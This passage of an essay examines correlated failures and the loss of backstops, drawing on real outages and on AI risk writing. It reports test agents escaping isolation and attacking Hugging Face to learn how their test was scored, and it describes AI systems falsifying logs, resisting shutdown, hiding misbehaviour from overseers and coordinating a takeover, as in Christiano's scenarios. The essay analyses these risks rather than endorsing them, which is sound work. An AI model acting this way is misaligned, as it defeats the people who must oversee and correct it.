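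This is a reason to keep the pharmacist, but it doesn't prove that backups are generally harmful. If the hospital keeps all three checks and they stay independent apart from the common cause, only about one dangerous prescription in 9,250 gets through.

### Safety as a matter of control

Nancy Leveson, who also helped run the experiment on independently written programs, accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis, but she and her co-authors reject his conclusion that accidents are unavoidable. They think he reached it because redundancy was the only remedy he considered seriously. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen the coupling or add an interlock that physically blocks a dangerous action. They don't need to foresee every cause of an accident to limit its effects, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink. A mechanical limit on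 a bedside pump's dose would stop a thousandfold error, whichever model made it.

Dulac and colleagues also argue that accidents can happen when nothing has failed. In 1999, the legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during descent. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as designed. Similarly, if a regulator's warning leads all twenty hospitals to switch off their assistants, everyone has acted correctly, but the region still runs short of pharmacists.

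Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system and as a problem of control. Accidents happen when inadequate control lets the system go outside safe limits. A 2026 essay that borrows the title of her book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies this approach to loss of control over AI. Its author had worked on such risks at the British government's AI Security Institute. According to the essay, anyone who controls a system must be able to observe it, understand it, decide what to do and act. A developer that relies on activity logs can't observe a system that has falsified them, and a regulator may get good information but have too few experts to understand it.

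The hospitals' monitoring can fail in the same ways. A safety office that only compares hospitals can't see a fault they all share, a team with 400 reports can't understand them all in a day, and an office that can't make the vendor reverse an update can do little even if it understands the problem.

The essay describes loss of control as a process in which one breach makes the next easier, rather than as a single moment. It also points out that, unlike a reactor or a dam, an AI system can act on the people and tools that oversee it, for instance by copying itself to other computers, sabotaging research or influencing politicians. If AI takes over more of a company's research, fewer employees are left to notice or report a problem. In the hospital example, backstops fail because they happen to share something with the assistants. An AI system that worked against its overseers could disable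 backstops deliberately, in whichever order suited it. The essay offers a framework and does not estimate how likely this is. It also suggests that AI could strengthen oversight, for example by helping investigators trace what other AI systems have done.

### Decisions made years before

People can also lose control of a system long before anyone uses it. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that applications of normal accident theory and high reliability theory to military software pay too little attention to how armed forces buy and develop it. Contractors often settle the requirements at the start and let users try the software only near the end, when changes are expensive.

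In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Its software kept time less accurately the longer it ran. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction. They gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

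Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, and a Patriot radar locked on to a third, whose pilot destroyed the battery. The crew in the first shootdown had about a minute to decide. Ding traces much of the trouble to problems with identifying friendly aircraft, which nobody had fixed after they appeared in training and testing. He accepts that one incident fits Perrow's theory well, because Patriot radars working close together produced false missile tracks that would have been hard to predict.

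Ding contrasts these failures with the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, which an Air Force team had developed in close contact with its users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team repaired it within 12 hours. Ding compares this one success, from a 17-day operation, with three failures chosen because people often cite them, so the comparison can't establish how much safer this way of working is. But the cases do suggest that choices designers made years earlier partly determine how long a crew has to decide.

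An AI vendor makes the same kind of choice when it decides whether a dose goes straight to the pump or waits for a pharmacist. Every hospital that buys the product then has the same amount of time to react. Close contact with users should help the vendor learn where that time is too short. But it also tends to mean frequent updates, and each update could bring a new fault to every hospital on the same night.

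## How far have real failures gone down this path?

In July 2024 a security company's update crashed 8.5 million computers, and in November 2026 seven large American organisations had outages within six days. In both cases ordinary software failed, not AI, but many of the affected systems had something in common, and public records are detailed enough to trace which backstops worked. AI systems have also failed together, most seriously in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

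None of these cases resembles the failure of the prescription assistants, which all miss the same dangerous pair of drugs. A failure like that may never be reported, so we can learn more from the known cases about overloaded backups and repair teams than about failures that nobody notices.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a routine update, and many Windows computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a fault dating from February, when the company gave Falcon a new way to detect attacks. One file listed 21 pieces of information to check for each event, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every detection rule accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never looked there. One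 rule in the July update needed the 21st value. Falcon tried to read an entry that didn't exist, and because it runs partly in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught this, but they had the same gap. The twelve automated test cases also accepted anything in the 21st place. Another program validated each new rule before release, but CrowdStrike had built it assuming that Falcon would supply all 21 values, so it approved the faulty rule. The first few rules of this type had worked in the field, which made the feature look safe.

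Falcon contains AI models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty rules were separate from them. This was a failure of ordinary software. It was also a failure of a backstop, because customers had installed Falcon to protect them from attacks.

*The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the crashes affected less than 1% of Windows machines. They still disrupted flights, banks and hospitals around the world. The damage a product's failure can do therefore depends less on its share of all computers than on which organisations use it and whether their neighbours use it too.

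CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes. But many computers crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so somebody had to go to each one. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in rural North Carolina, recorded 8,647 crashes, equivalent to about 60% of its 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them once the correction was available. Staff had to repair the other 729 by hand, typically by starting Windows in a restricted mode and deleting the faulty file. Nobody has established that the same proportion applied to all 8.5 million affected devices, but if it did, about 700,000 would have needed repair by hand.

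ECU Health's fallbacks mostly worked. The electronic record system kept running, although staff could not reach it from a crashed computer. Clinical staff had received mobile phones in the months before, and many used them to keep giving medicines when nearby computers were down. The organisation also sent out specialists who knew both the software and the wards. They phoned every unit, marked computers already reported with sticky notes, and reassured staff who had read online that it was a cyberattack. Most devices were working within 24 hours.

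Luck also helped, because the update arrived at 12:09 a.m. in North Carolina, when few people were using the record system. Many of the servers that provide access to it were idle, so they avoided the crash. The same update reached Sydney just after 2 p.m. Dennis and colleagues also report that staff noticed the first crashes at 1:30 a.m. but did not alert the executive on call until 3:40, a delay that would have done more harm on a busy afternoon. They conclude that operations continued as usual, but they were judging their own organisation's performance.

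Other hospitals had a harder time. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) provides the broadest measurement. The study monitored hospitals' internet addresses from outside and recorded which services stopped responding. It found disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 American hospitals. About 58% of these services either had no clinical role or were impossible to classify, which leaves over 400 with some connection to patient care.

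This is good evidence that one update can disrupt hundreds of hospitals at once. It doesn't measure injuries or deaths, because an outside observer can see that a service has stopped but not whether a patient was treated late. The method would also miss ward computers that aren't visible from the internet.

CrowdStrike's failure therefore reached the third step of the argument in places. A great many computers failed on the same day, so staff had to use paper records and repair the machines by hand, and some hospitals clearly struggled. But ordinary IT staff could do the repairs, and they didn't have to find the fault themselves because CrowdStrike had already published the fix. By 29 July, the number of affected-type installations online was back to about 99% of its level in the week before the update.

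### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Microsoft's outage started with a fault that was just as old, but that fault could do harm only under several other conditions. About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, which includes the email service Exchange Online and the meeting service Teams. Their requests pass through gateways, which are groups of servers that direct each request to the right service.

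ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces a statement by Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible. In July, the company began installing a fix on the gateway servers gradually over several weeks, and it saw no problems for more than three months. But the fix contained a defect that, under heavy load, could leave processes inside a server waiting for one another until the machine stopped responding. Newer machines with more processor cores were more vulnerable, and Microsoft had mainly tested the change on weaker ones.

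At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Teams switched from one gateway system to a second, which also carried Exchange Online. Microsoft keeps two systems of different design so that services can move between them when one has trouble. The switch therefore used the backup as intended, and it brought extra traffic to the servers with the defect. Nearly 14% of those servers were already out of use. Lamanna attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, while El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) cites the company's later report that they were offline for maintenance. The missing servers did no harm by themselves, because the rest had spare capacity.

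About 15 hours later, American traffic reached its daily peak and servers began to freeze. Microsoft's systems redirected traffic from the frozen servers to those that still worked, which then froze too. If traffic is spread evenly, losing 14% of the servers gives each remaining one 16% more work. Losing half doubles the load, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America had stopped responding. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), the barriers that should have confined the failure to one group of servers failed, and redirected traffic spread the problem worldwide.

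So the joint failure was a cascade. The servers shared a defect, but most of them froze because others had frozen first. It also looks like one of Perrow's system accidents, since the defect, the switch and the missing servers were each harmless alone. Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, that the main problem was missing servers rather than a surge in traffic.

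Repair was slow because, as in the CrowdStrike outage, each machine had to be fixed separately. Working in batches, engineers took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the correction, restarted it again and returned it to the pool. Exchange Online and the services that depend on it were down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), and Microsoft declared the incident over early on 14 November.

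Exchange Online's time limit for delivering mail came close to running out. The service normally keeps trying to deliver a message for 24 hours. Under that limit, a message sent at the start of the incident and blocked throughout would have had ten minutes left when service returned. Microsoft extended the limit to 48 hours during the incident and later found no business mail that was permanently lost.

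Human fallback worked less well. International Business Times reports that hundreds of British hospitals, family doctors' practices and community health services had problems. Some cancelled operations, some worked from paper records, and urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer, were disrupted. A hospital group in Toronto declared an infrastructure emergency. One consultancy estimated the worldwide economic loss at about $7 billion, although such estimates depend heavily on how much of the interrupted work people did later.

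This was also a failure of ordinary software. Microsoft ruled out both an attack and AI as causes, but its AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that stopped.

### The flight stop of 13 November 2026

The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. Air traffic control centres share a telecommunications network maintained by a contractor, L3Harris. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was replacing equipment on it. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) gives the account that FAA head Bryan Bedford presented to Congress on 1 December. The main fibre-optic line had an undetected defect. The technician went ahead with installing a new router despite difficulties, and excessive traffic flowed through the backup copper line.

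Older equipment on the network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. Radio and radar links were affected at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. As with Microsoft, a backup spread part of the problem.

Several safeguards still worked. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and critical medical, police and military flights continued. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Engineers stabilised the network by blocking the El Dorado site and another in Amarillo, Texas. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, nearly five hours after the trouble started.

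The flight stop was the most effective protection. Unlike an aircraft in the air, one at the gate can wait. By keeping more aircraft from taking off, controllers reduced their work to what the remaining radios and radar could support. The stop also caused delays. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA says the stop did not cause all of the cancellations. Over three days, operators cancelled more than 18,000 flights, and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers.

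Investigators agree that network equipment failed, but they haven't settled why. WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that the contractor, L3Harris, blames two incompatible types of router and says a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse. L3Harris did not explain why 68 devices of the same model were already running without trouble. It said it had asked the manufacturer to change the software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no such request. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of the FAA's oversight.

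### Did a rush to patch software connect the outages?

More outages came after the weekend. Two Los Angeles Times articles, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* and *'It's not fine'*, record what each organisation said about its own outages.

| November 2026 | Organisation | What went wrong | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other services down | Defect from July, extra traffic, missing servers |
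| 13th | FAA | Radio and radar unstable, departures stopped | Router installation, with details in dispute |
| 16th | JPMorgan Chase | Transactions delayed | Internal software bug |
| 16th | United Airlines | Departures delayed | System outage, no detailed cause |
| 17th | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare disrupted | Internal update |
| 17th | Marriott | Trouble signing in to website and app | Technical issue |
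| 17th | National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified internal network offline | Scheduled maintenance |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link between the outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack and coordinated action by another state. Duffy said an AI tool the FAA had recently introduced played no part in the flight stop.

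Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, offered a different explanation. He saw "good reason to believe" that the disruptions were unintended results of efforts to make systems safer. AI can now find security flaws in enormous numbers of systems very quickly, he argued, so companies and agencies feel pressure to patch the flaws immediately and often all at once.

On this view, the systems can fail together without sharing a fault. Suppose a warning about a widely used programming language leads all twenty hospitals to update and restart their servers on the same weekend. One hospital has an old disk that doesn't survive the restart, another has a forgotten setting, and a third has two programs that no longer work together. The updates and restarts expose these unrelated faults all at once. Hospitals could fail this way even if they had carefully bought different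 equipment.

Warner and the administration contradict each other less than they seem to. An outage can have its own technical cause, with no attack involved, and still result from a rush that affected everybody. Clayton himself attributed the outages to many organisations patching and upgrading old systems. He was most specific about the NSA. In October, researchers had used AI to help find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and urgent calls for updates followed. Clayton said some systems did not "come back up" as expected after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA.

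The explanation fits the two largest cases badly. Microsoft's defect dates from July, months before the PHP warning, and surfaced only when traffic changed. Microsoft described the change that introduced it as part of a network capacity upgrade. The FAA was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued. JPMorgan's bug and Apple's update could have come from hurried patching, but neither company has said so, and the public explanations for United and Marriott are too vague to support or rule it out.

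So the evidence supports Warner on only one of the seven outages, and that evidence comes from Clayton; the NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. Warner's wider point is better supported, as the Associated Press reported that patching after the PHP warning had already led to some limited outages and delays elsewhere. If he is right about the rest, AI contributed by exposing flaws faster than people could safely fix them. These would still be failures of ordinary software, because no AI system had to malfunction.

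### Could seven outages in six days be a coincidence?

T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared cause. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule it out. Neither gave a figure for how often such outages normally happen, though whether coincidence is a plausible explanation depends almost entirely on that rate.

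If outages occur independently, at an average of λ a week, the probability of exactly k in a given week is

λᵏe^(−λ)/k!

The Poisson distribution is the standard model for independent events that arrive at a steady rate. With an average of one outage a week, the chance of six or more in a particular week is about one in 1,700, and the chance of that happening in at least one week of the year is about 3%. With an average of two a week, the yearly chance is 58%.

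The outages ran from a Thursday to the following Tuesday, however, and nobody had chosen that week in advance. People would have been just as struck by a cluster in any seven days. A standard approximation for clusters of this kind gives much higher chances:

| Average outages a week | Six or more in at least one of 52 fixed weeks | Six or more in any seven days of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
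| 1 | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 58% | about 92% |
| 3 | 99% | over 99% |

A coincidence looks remarkable at the outage rate in the first row and almost certain at the rate in the last, and nobody has established which is closer to the usual rate. The rate depends on what counts as an outage. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* describes several at Microsoft in January 2026 alone, including more than seven hours of trouble in one of its cloud regions and 42 minutes of problems with the Copilot assistant in North America. If these count, two or three a week across all large American organisations would not be surprising. Outages as bad as Microsoft's in November are much rarer, and the flight stop was the country's longest in 25 years.

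News coverage also complicates the count. Trouble signing in to Marriott's app would hardly be national news in an ordinary week, but after the flight stop journalists were looking for more examples. A fair count would require choosing the threshold first, then including every outage above it for at least a year. That would probably lower the rate for serious outages, but also remove some of the seven from the cluster.

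Big failures have come close together before. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* describes an outage in October 2025, about a week after the large one at Amazon Web Services. A faulty configuration change took down some of the servers that deliver content for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the extra traffic spread the problem to regions that had been working. A software bug had disabled the protection meant to block such changes. The two outages attracted the same kind of attention, though two in a fortnight are easier to attribute to chance than seven in six days.

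The 3% is the probability of such a week if outages were independent and averaged one a week. Even if that figure were firm, it would not mean a 97% chance that these outages had a common cause. To calculate that chance, we would also need to know how likely a common cause was beforehand and how often it would produce a cluster like this one.

Suppose a rush to patch raises the average from one outage a week to two, while each outage remains independent of the others. The chance of a bad fixed week within a year then rises from 3% to 58%. Officials who looked for a link between any two outages would correctly find none, even though the rush to patch had caused about half of them. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to compare the number of outages over many months rather than a single week, before and after warnings such as the one about PHP.

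### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI systems themselves failing together came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

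The agents shared a developer, a test and, through the board, information. METR judged that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The test therefore seems to have been the trigger, since it gave every agent the same reason to look into the scoring.

Isolation was the first backstop to fail. It should have limited a badly behaved agent to what it could do alone. Once the agents could communicate, they could use one another's discoveries, so the 700 were not 700 separate failures. Part of the episode was probably a cascade, in which agents followed what they read on the board. The totals can't show how many would have attacked Hugging Face without the board.

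OpenAI's monitoring was also too slow. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to the test. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI then acted to contain the agents, and in August it announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. The harm was limited, and because the main target was one company, the incident provides little evidence about what happens when twenty organisations need help at once.

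About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part, which bears on the idea that similar AI systems will all do the same thing. They may have received different tasks, never read the relevant messages, or read them and declined. How much protection variety offers would depend on which explanation is right. But the other 700 agents were more than enough to do damage, and for many backstops it makes little difference whether all the systems fail or only slightly more than half.

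### When AI services go down

AI services also fail by becoming unavailable, often because of a problem outside the model. A configuration change interrupted Copilot in January 2026, and Microsoft restored it by reversing the change. In November it went down again, along with the gateways. Staff who turned to Copilot because their email had stopped would have found it down too, since both depended on the same servers.

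AI companies can also depend on their competitors. International Business Times lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the November outage affected, because they rely on Microsoft. It doesn't report that customers lost access to their models, so the companies may have lost only office email. Even that could slow a repair if an AI company had its own outage at the same time and its engineers couldn't reach one another in the usual way.

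The most striking joint outage so far was on the morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down together and their owners gave separate explanations. The calculation about coincidence applies here too. If each service independently has some trouble on one day in ten, all three will have trouble on the same day once in 1,000 days. If each has trouble on one day in five, the coincidence would be unsurprising, because it would happen about three times a year.

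Trouble at the same moment would be much rarer. If each outage lasts an hour and begins at a random time, the services that have trouble one day in five would all be down together on about one day in 24,000, or once in 65 years. But real outages don't begin at random times. Many people start work and open an AI assistant in the same few hours, and companies make changes while their engineers are awake. Services with separate computers and faults can therefore go down together on a busy morning, when their customers most need one of them to keep working.

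## When would the loss of backstops amount to a catastrophe?

The failures of 2024 and 2026 exhausted some backstops for hours or days, but none was a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means harm so large or lasting that ordinary recovery does not follow. If twenty hospitals lose their AI assistants for a day and several patients die, the hospitals can still recover, because they have their staff, medicines and money the next morning. It would be a catastrophe if most of them closed and the region went without hospital care for years.

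Much of the writing on AI uses a stricter standard. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction or a permanent dictatorship would count, but the loss of one region's hospitals would not.

### What else has to go wrong

When every backstop is gone, harm builds up, but people can still end it by repairing the system. For a catastrophe, at least one of these must also be true:

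- The outage outlasts reserves of food, fuel, medicine or cash.
- Repair depends on the systems that have failed.
- The harm continues because the faulty system keeps running.
- Somebody or something acts to prevent recovery.

A fault could also do enormous harm in its first minutes, before any backstop could act, but in that case losing the backstops would make no difference.

How long a reserve lasts depends heavily on how much people can still do by hand. Suppose an AI system orders insulin for every pharmacy in the region, and the pharmacies hold ten days' stock. If the system fails and all deliveries stop, the insulin runs out after ten days. If staff can keep a fraction g of deliveries going by telephone, a stock of R days lasts

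R/(1 − g) days

If 60% of the usual deliveries still arrive, ten days' stock of insulin lasts 25 days, and if 90% arrive, it lasts 100. A mediocre manual fallback therefore gains more time than doubling the stock would. But if frightened patients collect twice as much insulin as usual, the same stock with 60% of deliveries lasts only about seven days.

Most large power stations need electricity to start, so electricity companies keep a few that can start without it in case the grid fails. AI developers have a similar problem if their engineers use a model to find faults in the computers that run it. The engineers could still work without the model, as everyone did a few years ago, but they would be slower. Eventually, a team might have nobody who had ever done the job that way.

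A system can keep doing harm because nobody knows that it needs repair. Suppose the twenty assistants recommend antibiotics a little too readily. Each patient seems to do well, but after several years resistant infections are common throughout the region. The vendor could correct the model in an afternoon, but the bacteria would still be resistant.

Ransomware gangs often try to destroy a victim's backups before they lock its computers, so that paying seems like the only way to recover. An AI system that resisted shutdown could also prevent recovery.

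### Christiano's account of a failure with no recovery

In a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano gave what seems to be the first clear statement of this danger for AI. He imagined a future in which AI systems do more and more of society's important work. Occasionally one fails badly; an automated company might run off with money, for example. People fix each problem as it appears. They may even become so good at this that they never suffer a medium-sized failure that might persuade them to spend heavily on safety.

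As society depends more and more on AI systems, Christiano argued, it eventually reaches a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". He thought the failure would probably come when society was already weakened by a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would face conditions unlike those in their training and fail. Their failures would push conditions further from what other systems were trained on, so those would fail too, and frightened people would add mistakes of their own.

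Christiano gave no formula, but a simple model shows how a point of no recovery can arise even if systems fail no more often than before. Suppose four repair teams each restore one hospital a day. For every ten hospitals that are down, three more fail by the next day because diverted patients overwhelm them. If D hospitals are down today, the number tomorrow is

D + 0.3D − 4

If 10 hospitals are down at the start, all are working again after six days. If 16 are down, all 20 are down after four days, and from then on hospitals fail again as fast as the teams restore them. The tipping point is 4/0.3, or about 13 hospitals. If the hospitals depended less on their assistants, so that only one more failed for every 10 down, the tipping point would be 40. The region has only 20 hospitals, so it would recover from any failure.

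Part of this happened during Microsoft's outage in November 2026. Barik, in *Microsoft global outage*, reports that some restarted servers stopped responding again when traffic returned. Engineers stopped these repeat failures by correcting the servers as well as restarting them, which is like lowering the 0.3 in the formula. The model's main weakness is that it assumes nobody does this. In a real region, managers would soon stop sending patients to hospitals that were about to fail, and help would arrive from outside.

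### Accident or takeover

Christiano's scenario has an accidental version and a deliberate one. In the accidental version, the AI systems' aims play no part. They break down together, and people can't restore them before the damage becomes permanent.

Christiano worried more about the version in which some of the systems seek influence. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence for its own sake would also perform well, so that people would rely on it. It would behave as long as people could correct it. Once people could no longer recover from a joint failure, it could gain more from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. In Christiano's view, this differs from a normal accident because people would be left with powerful systems they probably couldn't get rid of.

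*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) explains why such systems might act at the same time by comparing them to people deciding whether to join a coup. Rebelling is a losing strategy if each system expects the others to side with humans, so all of them behave, but joining in makes sense if each expects the others to rebel. A war or another shock could move them from one state to the other.

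Suppose each AI system would gain one unit of whatever it wants from a successful takeover and lose nine from a failed one. It should join an attempt only if it thinks the chance of success is above 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. If a continent-wide blackout raises every system's estimate from 50% to 95%, they all have reason to rebel that day, though none has developed a new fault. The blackout is a common trigger because the systems weigh their chances in the same way.

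Christiano also doubts that correcting small failures always helps as much as it seems to. If a system disables a server and its developers train it not to do that again, he thinks it could learn either to behave or to misbehave only when nobody can catch it. Spreading failures out normally helps because people learn from the early ones, but the systems might also learn from them when they can misbehave without being caught.

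The deliberate version requires much more than the accidental one, because the systems must seek influence, hide that they are seeking it, and act together. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their plausibility at "tens of percent". The agents that broke into Hugging Face did act together, but apparently to learn how their test was scored, so the incident is poor evidence that AI systems seek lasting influence.

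One critic fairly complained that the 2019 essay was vague about what the failing systems would be doing. The essay also left unclear whether AI would have to control armies before a failure became irreversible, or only basic infrastructure. An accidental failure would be catastrophic if something people need to survive were unavailable for longer than their reserves last. A takeover would also require a way to stop people from rebuilding, which need not be an army but is much harder to obtain.

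### Outages have always ended

An obvious objection is that large computer failures end within hours or days. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 62 major outages at four large internet companies between January 2020 and 10 November 2026, 18 of them in 2026. Three outages at Microsoft's Azure that year lasted about 12, 20 and 22 hours. The longest began when lightning disturbed the cooling at a group of data centres. A Microsoft 365 outage on 12 November disrupted organisations in at least 74 countries and lasted about a day, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026).

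If each outage had a 5% chance of being unrecoverable, a run of 62 recoveries would happen only about 4% of the time, so we can reasonably reject a figure that high. But the record doesn't rule out a 1% chance, because such a run would then happen 54% of the time. At 2026's rate of about 21 outages a year, a 1% chance would mean an unrecoverable outage roughly every five years.

The engineers had power, food and working tools, and no one was trying to stop them. These are better reasons than the count to think the true chance is much lower, but they apply only while the conditions for catastrophe are absent. The record also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so we can't use it to estimate how long a silent fault might last.

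### Would the most powerful systems risk a crash?

Another objection applies only to the deliberate version. The most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they should want to prevent one and to police the others. A critic of the 2019 essay compared them to world leaders. Society might not recover if every leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely, because leaders have no good way to coordinate the coups.

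Others replied that strong coordination may be unnecessary. In early twentieth-century China, many military commanders became warlords in the same period without needing a common plan. Most leaders of rich democracies also have little to gain from a coup because they already hold power, whereas AI systems might have more to gain if they expected people to take their influence away. Christiano's comparison with a coup also suggests that strong coordination may be unnecessary, because systems deter one another only as long as each expects the rest to resist.

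The objection is a reason to think a takeover is less likely among AI systems whose position is secure. But developers replace their models often, and a system about to be replaced has little to protect. The critic also suggested that coordination would be difficult for AI systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for ones as powerful as countries. If that is right, the objection is strong today but would weaken as people gave AI systems more control.

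This argument doesn't apply to accidental failures, because a system with a hidden fault doesn't choose when to fail. Large banks also had a great deal to lose in 2008, and that didn't prevent the crisis.

### Much of the economy would keep working

Some organisations use AI for almost everything and others hardly at all, so a failure of every AI system would still leave much of the economy running. The November outage, though not an AI failure, shows how uneven the effects can be. Barik reports that most calls and messages on Teams still worked while Outlook email failed. Two Indian airlines had trouble with customer email but kept flying. Links between Microsoft's programs and the AI services of OpenAI and Anthropic also broke. According to Financial Express, British police forces could not receive crime reports online and asked people to phone about urgent matters.

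These are good examples of loose coupling, but the same outage shows the limits of the argument. Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions might be late because the health service relied on the affected email. The medicines were in stock and the pharmacists were at work, yet one missing step could have delayed patients' treatment. Similarly, if supplying a drug takes five steps and only one uses AI, losing that step can still stop the supply. The share of firms or tasks that use AI is therefore a poor guide to the danger. It matters more whether AI has become the only practical way to do something essential.

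People have lived with this kind of dependence on the power grid for generations. When an audience member at Christiano's talk suggested that a large fraction of humanity would die if the grid went out, Christiano agreed that this was plausible. Dependence on AI would be worse only if its failures were more likely to happen everywhere at once, or harder to notice and reverse.

### The millennium bug

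Y2K, the expected failure of old software on 1 January 2000, is the best-known case of a feared simultaneous failure that never happened. Governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, but people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented it.

Many of the programmers who did the work say that it prevented a disaster. They found real faults, some of which stopped programs when testers set the clocks forward. Sceptics point to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which prepared much less and had little more trouble. But those countries used a lot of software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, and some of them relied less on computers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the work prevented a disaster.

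Both sides may be partly right. The faults were real, but many would have printed a wrong date instead of stopping a machine, and they would not all have appeared at midnight. In Sheffield, England, a computer that screened for Down's syndrome miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the new year. The error went unnoticed for several months, and more than 150 women received wrong results after most people had stopped watching for such faults.

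It matters for AI which explanation is right. If experts exaggerated the danger, they may also be underestimating how well society copes when many systems misbehave, which would be reassuring. If preparation made the difference, that is less reassuring, because programmers knew exactly what the fault was and could search for it line by line, whereas a developer can't search a foundation model that way for a drug interaction it never learned.

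### A sudden end to a gradual process

Writers on AI catastrophe disagree about whether it would arrive suddenly or build up. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls these views the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. In a decisive catastrophe, an AI far more capable than people abruptly ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

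Her example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2040. By then, fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't organise a joint response because trust between people and institutions is already gone. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

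The scenario is a thought experiment in which almost everything goes wrong, with no estimate of how likely that is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly disruption spread during COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach everywhere, but weak evidence that recovery would be impossible, since most economies and hospitals recovered.

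Bales describes how earlier harms could make a later one worse. Dealing with each harm uses money, staff and attention that are then unavailable for the next. Frequent disasters also wear people out. Wealthy people, who have much of the power to act, may not notice how bad things are if they can pay for private hospitals when public ones close. He thinks it plausible enough to examine that this could end in catastrophe, but doesn't claim that it will.

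The backstop in this account is society's general ability to respond, which recovers very slowly. If public trust takes ten years to return, two scandals five years apart effectively happen together, because the second arrives before trust has recovered from the first, even though every pharmacist and repair team recovered long before. An accumulative catastrophe can therefore also be a joint failure, on a much longer timescale.

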